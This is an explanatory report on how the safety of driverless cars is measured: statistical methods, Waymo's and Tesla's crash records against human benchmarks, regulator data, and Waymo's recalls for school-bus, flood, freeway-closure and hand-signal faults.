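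A low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car's crashes may be deadlier on average than those of human drivers. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a car has 38 crashes per 100 million miles instead of the human 190, a reduction of 80%, the same ratio implies 0.22 deaths. Suppose the car also has a rare fault that causes one crash, killing one person, every 100 million miles. Its crash rate rises from 38 to 39, a change too small to notice, but its death rate rises from 0.22 to 1.22, which is worse than the human rate.

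There is good reason to doubt that the ratio carries over. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by a larger percentage than the total becomes a smaller share of all crashes. It cites a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. The remaining crashes are therefore a different mix from human drivers' crashes, and could be more or less deadly on average.

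Hard braking is an even more frequent stand-in for crashes. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for factors such as road type and ramps. Based on the study's coefficients, doubling the rate of hard braking would correspond to about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California.

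That is useful for finding dangerous roads, but it is weak evidence about whether a car is dangerous, because the study compared places, not drivers, and counted crashes of all severities together. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid stand-in. It should have similar causes to the crashes it represents, and it should be strongly correlated with them. Hard braking can fail the first condition in a driverless car. The car brakes hard when it notices a danger late, but if it never detects a pedestrian, it doesn't brake, and the log shows no hard braking before the collision.

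### Extrapolating from near misses

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Extreme value theory is a way to estimate that probability from near misses. Engineers originally used it for problems such as deciding how high to build a sea wall when the records were too short to include the worst flood.

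The method needs a continuous measure of danger. One is the brake threat number, the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the car can manage. At 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers collect all the peaks above some threshold *u* and fit a curve to them. According to the theory, if *u* is high enough, the share of these peaks that reach a level *x* is about

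[1 + *k*(*x* − *u*)/*s*]^(−1/*k*)

where *s* sets the scale of the curve and *k* its shape. Setting *x* to 1 gives the share of near misses that would end in a collision, even if the data contain none.

The result depends heavily on *k*. Suppose the brake threat number exceeds 0.5 once in 1,000 miles, and *s* is 0.05.

| Shape *k* | Near misses per collision | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | no collisions | never |
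| −0.05 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.05 | 3,300 | 3.3 million |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 million |

With 400 near misses, which would take 400,000 miles to collect, the standard error of *k* is about 0.05. One standard error either way therefore spans a factor of about 300 in the collision rate. (In practice the estimate of *s* shifts as well and offsets some of this.)

The measure of danger matters too. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) found that measures based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked best. Time to collision, by contrast, reaches zero only at impact.

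There is some evidence that the method works. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to a field test of 250,000 km and got estimates that were reasonable compared with crash statistics. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, have since used it on field data from Volvo cars to estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. But the 2017 comparison was limited to rear-end collisions, where near misses and crashes differ only in degree, and it didn't test whether the method predicts deaths. A car that fails to detect a wall measures no danger before it crashes, so the curve doesn't account for that failure.

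### Which miles count?

The rule of three assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same for all *n* miles. This assumption fails when the car gets new software or sensors, or drives in a new city. New sensors also usually require retraining the networks that process their data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same software version.

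A hypothetical developer has a fleet that drives a million miles a day and has covered 300 million miles without a death. The developer issues a major release every six months, and the latest came out 60 days ago.

- Counting all 300 million miles, the upper bound is one death per 100 million miles, slightly better than human drivers.
- Counting only the 60 million miles since the release, the bound is five deaths per 100 million miles, or 4.6 times the human rate.

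The developer needs 275 days to collect 275 million miles, but it replaces the software after about 180, so at this rate it will never show by this method that the version on the road is as safe as a human. It would need a fleet that drives 1.5 million miles a day, and even then it would get the result just as the next release came out. For reported injuries, it needs only 3.9 million miles without one, which takes four days, so it can check each release for a large increase in ordinary crashes within a week or two.

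Counting the 240 million miles in full assumes that the new release is no worse than the old ones. The update that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault shows that this can be false, though discarding the miles seems wasteful because most of the car hasn't changed. A safety record from one city may not hold in another either. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. Applying the Phoenix reduction to San Francisco would have predicted fewer than half the crashes that Waymo had there.

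### Adding what the developer already knows

Bayesian inference can combine road miles with a developer's other evidence from simulation, test tracks and the design of the car. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as the car is driven more miles. When there are few or no deaths, however, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify.

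Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues ask the assessor for a goal *g*, the death rate that the developer was aiming for, and the probability *c* that the car has achieved it. They also set a lower limit on the death rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. Many priors fit these constraints, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

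For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability *c* exactly at the goal and the rest just above *p*, the limit that the developer wants to prove. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the rate is within the limit are

*c*/(1 − *c*) × exp[(*p* − *g*)*n*]

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which gives

*n* = [ln 19 − ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))]/(*p* − *g*)

Let *p* be the human death rate, and let the goal be a car 100 times safer.

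| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while a sceptic needs far more. The last row shows that raising prior confidence from 90% to 95% replaces 69 million miles of driving.

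The 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human would have to come from evidence gathered before it drives on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify separately from the neural networks. This is the right kind of evidence, but a backup simple enough to verify may not be capable enough to justify 90% confidence, because even stopping safely can require understanding the scene, as the Cruise crash showed.

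With 90% prior confidence and a floor of one death in 10^15 miles, the same method requires 69 million miles if there are no deaths, but about 1.6 billion if there is one. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

The method also offers a middle way between counting all the old miles and counting none. Suppose a car has driven 69 million death-free miles, just enough for 95% confidence, and the developer then moves it to a new city or updates its software. The additional miles depend on how confident the assessor is that the change has not made the car less safe:

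- With complete confidence, it needs no more miles.
- With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million.
- With 80% confidence, it needs another 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed, because there was 90% confidence in the original car's engineering goal but only the weaker assurance that the changed car is probably no worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through a similar case, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter evidence applies to summer.

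The main advantage of conservative Bayesian inference is that it makes these assumptions visible, but the miles of driving are still necessary. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it.

### Why miles per intervention mislead

Each time a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, it counts as a disengagement. California made companies report disengagements, and "miles per disengagement" or "miles per intervention" became a popular way to rank self-driving cars. These measures are attractive because takeovers are far more common than crashes.

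The takeover rate, like a supervised crash record, depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when the software would have coped, and an inattentive one misses a danger that happens to pass without harm. Drivers probably grow less watchful as the software improves, so takeovers may fall faster than failures do. Zhao and colleagues add that judging companies by their takeover rate gives them a reason to improve the rate instead of safety. The easiest ways to do that are to drive on quieter roads and to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

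A count of interventions doesn't show what would have happened without them. If a car goes 100,000 miles between interventions, it can match the human death rate on its own only if no more than about one in 900 interventions prevented a death. To estimate that share, engineers have to reconstruct each case and simulate what the car would have done next, which requires assumptions about how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

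Assessors also need to know how the software failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record how often a safety monitor was wrong but not whether each error was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

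A falling disengagement rate doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. After correcting the models for their past errors, they found the forecasts useful for planning tests. But such a forecast assumes that the latest software update continues the trend, so if the update has made the car worse, the forecast won't reflect it until failures appear.

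Each disengagement is still useful because it may reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The count can also show that a car is not ready to drive without safety drivers, for example if they have to prevent a crash every 10,000 miles.

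## What does the crash record of driverless fleets show?

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough driverless mileage for a detailed comparison with human drivers. By its own count and by an independent one, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on driving on freeways or in snow.

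### Waymo's figures up to June 2026

In September 2026, news reports said Waymo's cars had 95% fewer serious crashes. The figure comes from a Waymo post about its driving in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June. On its safety page, Waymo puts the distance at 271.3 million miles and compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over that distance.

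| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they account for chance variation but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

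The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and lists it as "unknown" until it has the report. A few late reports could therefore change the figure, but even six serious crashes would mean a reduction of 90%.

An average over several years could hide a recent software release that made the cars worse. Waymo's previous figures, up to March, also imply three serious crashes, so the company has since driven about 50 million miles without another confirmed serious crash. Human drivers would have had about ten over that distance. There were 27 more injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 per million up to March. The drop may be due to chance or late reports, but there is no sign that the cars got worse.

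The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of the remaining crashes. A car that stops at red lights and gives way avoids most intersection crashes, but it can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. The difference in head-on crashes with an airbag deployment (9 instead of 13) is small enough to be due to chance.

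### Building the human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments that raise the estimate.

Waymo corrects the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two reductions may be slightly understated.

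The second adjustment is for location. Human drivers crash more often per mile in dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights each area by the miles its cars drove there.

To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, removed Waymo's minor crashes rather than adjusting the human figures. They read the written account of every incident and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

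Judging whether a reasonable person would report a crash is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The federal records also mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable and 16% of those they rejected.

Waymo's injury crash rate is about 80% lower than the human rate whether the comparison adds the missing human crashes or removes the trivial Waymo ones. The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring when the results are broken down by city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

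| City | Human rate, IIHS | Same, corrected for unreported crashes | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate after the correction. The two rates cover different years, but most of the remaining gap presumably comes from location, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, and Waymo drives mostly in the dense parts.

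Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in all four cities, so the gap between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles mainly reflects different human rates. The size of the San Francisco reduction depends heavily on weighting the human rate by location, and it would be 64% with the corrected IIHS rate. Weighting by location is the better method in principle, since a driver in the city centre doesn't face suburban traffic, and Waymo publishes the mileage by area that others need to check its calculation.

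### What else moves the comparison?

Both the human and the Waymo figures include every crash a car is involved in, regardless of who caused it, so very large reductions are hard to reach because even a perfect driver gets hit. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only the crashes each driver caused would probably favour Waymo further, but it would require someone to assign blame. It could also hide a real fault, since a car that brakes for no reason is rarely blamed when another driver hits it from behind. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

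Crashes and crashed vehicles are also easy to confuse. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human rate is a per-vehicle figure such as 3.3. Using 1.9 instead understates the human rate by about 40%.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments in its own cars were 95% below the human rate, so empty cars can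 explain only part of the difference.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, objected that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study, published five months later, resolves much of this uncertainty, but making the trips equivalent is still a problem. Even with freeways excluded, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24% of the human drivers' crashes). Waymo's cars probably drive on slower streets than the average driver, which would make their crashes milder. However, 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. If they drive more at night, when human crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low and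 understates Waymo's advantage. Neither study adjusted for the time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it.

The average human driver is the right benchmark for whether replacing today's drivers reduces crashes, but it is a lower standard than the attentive driver in Waymo's NIEON model. Waymo says no public data exist for a similar comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

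The reductions have stayed fairly stable as mileage has grown. A peer-reviewed Waymo study in 2024 covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. At 127 million miles, Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Fortune.

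Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. In the second, which covered about 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

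The second study also tested whether Waymo's advantage comes from driving new cars with modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. Swiss Re's results are not fully independent because Waymo employees were among the authors, but the claims come from people with good reason to report their losses.

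### Tesla's first driverless report

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless taxis on 22 October 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese summary, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities by 18 October. Nobody had been injured, no airbag had deployed, and no car had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 9 injury crashes and 4 airbag deployments over the same distance.

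The table shows the probability that drivers with average human crash rates would match that record. The last column halves those rates, in case Tesla's human benchmark is twice as high as it should be.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none | Chance of none at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Airbag deployment | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| Fatal crash | 0.07 | 93% | 97% |

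The fatal crash figure uses the human rate in the IIHS data, about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles outside freeways.

If Tesla reported everything, this is good evidence that its driverless cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. By the rule of three, their injury rate is at most about a third of the human rate. The airbag result is weaker and only rules out rates above about three quarters of the human rate. The two probabilities can't be multiplied, since the same crash often injures someone and sets off an airbag. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths.

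Tesla's benchmark looks plausible. It works out to 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles, somewhat below Waymo's averages of 3.8 and 1.6. But Tesla's service runs only from 6 a.m. to midnight, so the benchmark is too high if it includes the hours after midnight, when human crash rates are high. Tesla also chose when to publish its first report, and companies are more likely to publish after a period with few or no crashes.

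A record of no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles doesn't show that Tesla is safer than Waymo. At Waymo's injury crash rate, Tesla would average about two injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about 12% of the time by chance.

More miles would soon help to settle this, provided Tesla says whether they were driverless. On 2 December, the company claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles without making clear whether they included supervised driving, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If all of them were driverless, the fleet would have averaged about 150,000 miles a day since the October report, roughly three times its pace between the one-million-mile mark reported in Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* and 18 October.

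### Crash reports filed with the regulator

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. The reports are the main outside check on company claims, but their raw totals are misleading.

Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles, because companies file updates and a carmaker and its contractor may both report the same crash. About a quarter of the incidents were not on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened under manual control. The researchers judged 78% of the remaining 736 too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Similarly, in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

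NHTSA raised its crash-reporting threshold in June 2025, bringing it closer to the one for police reports, so totals from before and after that date aren't comparable. The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

These gaps explain how Tesla's clean report can coexist with alarming headlines. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) covers eight crashes in the first two months of service of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a test driver. The eight crashes therefore don't contradict Tesla's claim of no injuries in driverless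 service, but the four low-speed collisions show that its record includes errors or bad luck.

Earlier comparisons include supervised driving. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covered a service that had started with safety monitors in the cars. A Fortune headline that month put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times that of human drivers. These comparisons are unreliable because human drivers don't report about 60% of their property-damage-only crashes to the police. But the monitors probably prevented some crashes, so the early record was not evidence that the cars were ready to drive alone.

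Motorhead argued in November that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its miles. This may be true, but checking it would require monthly mileage figures that separate driverless from supervised miles.

Most Tesla crashes in the federal data involve customers' cars with a driver who is supposed to be watching. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 such crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments between January and September, 414 of them off the highway. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver-assistance technology engaged in the third quarter of 2025. These figures come from supervised driving on a different mix of roads, so neither the deaths nor the low crash rate can be used to judge the driverless taxis.

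### Operators without published mileage

Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other US operators publish little or no mileage data. For Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, they found 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report. They judged the Cruise car a likely or possible main contributor in 9 of them (22%), compared with 10 crashes (16%) for Waymo. With so few crashes, this is only weak evidence that driverless fleets differ in quality.

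Nothing comparable to Waymo's data or the IIHS study appears to be available for Chinese fleets. The American reporting order doesn't cover driving in China, so crashes there by WeRide, Pony.ai or Baidu's Apollo Go are absent from the federal data. To assess these fleets, researchers would need a complete list of crashes by severity, the driverless mileage in each city, and a human crash rate for the same streets. Company totals of rides or kilometres provide at most part of the mileage data. Waymo's results are not a substitute, because they come from different software on different roads.

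### Deaths, freeways, bad weather and new cities

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo has three confirmed crashes in the category "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is still outstanding. Average human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, and none about 0.2% of the time. Without knowing how many of the three were fatal, the record is compatible with a large reduction in deaths but doesn't establish one.

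Even a clear result would be an average over all the software Waymo has used. The IIHS human rate also covers somewhat different streets and years, so the expected six could easily be four or eight.

There is no usable comparison between driverless cars and human drivers on freeways. IIHS had no driverless freeway miles to study, and Waymo excludes its own because there are too few. Good results on city streets are weak evidence for freeways, which have no pedestrians or traffic lights but much higher speeds, so a rare failure is more likely to kill. In the IIHS study area, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways.

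None of the five cities has much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor its human benchmark covers winter driving. Rain is a little better documented, but only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove on wet roads, we can't tell whether that low count reflects careful driving, dry cities or a service that stops in storms.

The evidence on new cities is more encouraging. In Atlanta, the newest of the five, Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 56. Austin shows that crash rates from the first miles are unreliable. IIHS found a crash rate there 3% above that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo's injury rate in Austin was 84% below its human benchmark. Waymo operates in ten more cities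 that its comparison doesn't yet include.

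## Why do fleets with low crash rates keep failing in the same rare situations?

A fleet can have few crashes and still repeat the same mistake for months, if the situation is rare and the mistake seldom causes a collision. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls that cover four such mistakes. Its cars drove past stopped school buses, continued into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes, and failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that describes a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all these cars, so it can remedy a defect by updating their software or changing where they drive.

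### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses.

These two requirements conflicted after a software release of 20 August 2025, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

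In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo states that its own monitoring found this event. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta that reached the media, so the two may be the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media reports. That month Waymo's engineers found out why cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.

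The fix reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more cases. Five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The rollout lasted until the 17th, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools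 while buses were loading and unloading, but Waymo refused.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier recall had solved their problem with school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the software fix was supposedly complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total number confidential and that a query is not a finding. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

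The fix may still have worked, at least partly. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the year since has included about eight months of school. With invented figures of 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3.

The later incidents may also have other causes. In its December 2025 request for information, NHTSA asked about any car that passed a school bus while children were getting on or off, or while the stop arm was starting to extend. The recall covered only cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early. In a 2026 Austin case, a car stopped behind a bus and then passed it after a human operator in Michigan helped it, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Correcting the priority rule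 doesn't prevent an operator from giving wrong advice.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down instead of stopping.

Most water on roads is shallow, so a car can usually slow down and drive through it safely. But cameras and lidar can't easily measure the depth of muddy water, and the same response is dangerous in the rare case of a deep flood because the car can lose control.

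Waymo restricted its service the same day, and the recall covered 3,791 cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding is higher. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. No final remedy had appeared in the public record by early December 2026.

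The restriction makes the dangerous situation less common but doesn't change how the car responds to it. It also depends on knowing where water will collect, and a burst water main can flood a road even on a dry day.

### Closed freeway lanes

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | A car in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone |
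| 19 April | 5 | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. The incidents involving seven Bay Area cars came later. In its filing, Waymo attributes the failures to failed recognition, wrong priorities or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). This is consistent with the software giving too much weight to other hazards, but one passenger's impression isn't enough to confirm it.

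The day after the Bay Area incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. On 16 June it began installing software that recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software, according to the amended filing with NHTSA.

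Cars entered closed lanes again on 5 November, when three drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes at once. It tried to pass them and, Rivers reports, briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. In the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial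 Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country too. Until then, it had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, it filed a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. Rivers reported on 30 November that keeping the cars off freeways was still the only remedy.

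The June fix may have failed, or the autumn closures may have exposed different faults. A missed sign on a ramp, a gap between cones and a rolling police roadblock all involve a lane the car should not use, but they don't look alike. A developer could improve how the car handles one without improving how it handles the others.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed its other November recall on the same day. This recall followed the collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update by 6 November, nearly two weeks before the filing.

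According to Rivers, the cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view. A human driver would remember the officer and wait. The update has been in use for only a month, and officers seldom direct traffic by hand, so there is little evidence yet from the road on whether it works.

### Errors after a correct detection

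The cars had detected the school buses and the floodwater, and one had obeyed the officer before the collision. On the freeways, the Phoenix cars failed to recognize the closure signs, but Waymo named wrong priorities as a possible cause of the Bay Area entries. Better cameras or lidar would therefore have prevented few of these failures. A detector for unfamiliar scenes probably wouldn't have helped with the buses either, because a stopped school bus is a familiar sight.

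The school-bus fault came from combining a rule against blocking priority vehicles with a new prediction method. The rule had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. The new method may well have been more accurate on average, and a test on recorded traffic might have shown that it predicted the movements of buses better. The fault appears only when a car with both parts waits for a bus and can decide to drive off, so finding it requires a closed-loop test of that scene.

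Fixes that change a car's priorities can also cause new errors. A car that never moves while a school bus is loading might block an ambulance. A car that gives construction zones priority over every other hazard might brake hard for cones left on the shoulder. Waymo has to test for these side effects as well as the original fault.

### One program in thousands of cars

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at a given junction, whereas human drivers make different ones. A reproducible failure therefore matters more in a fleet than in a single car.

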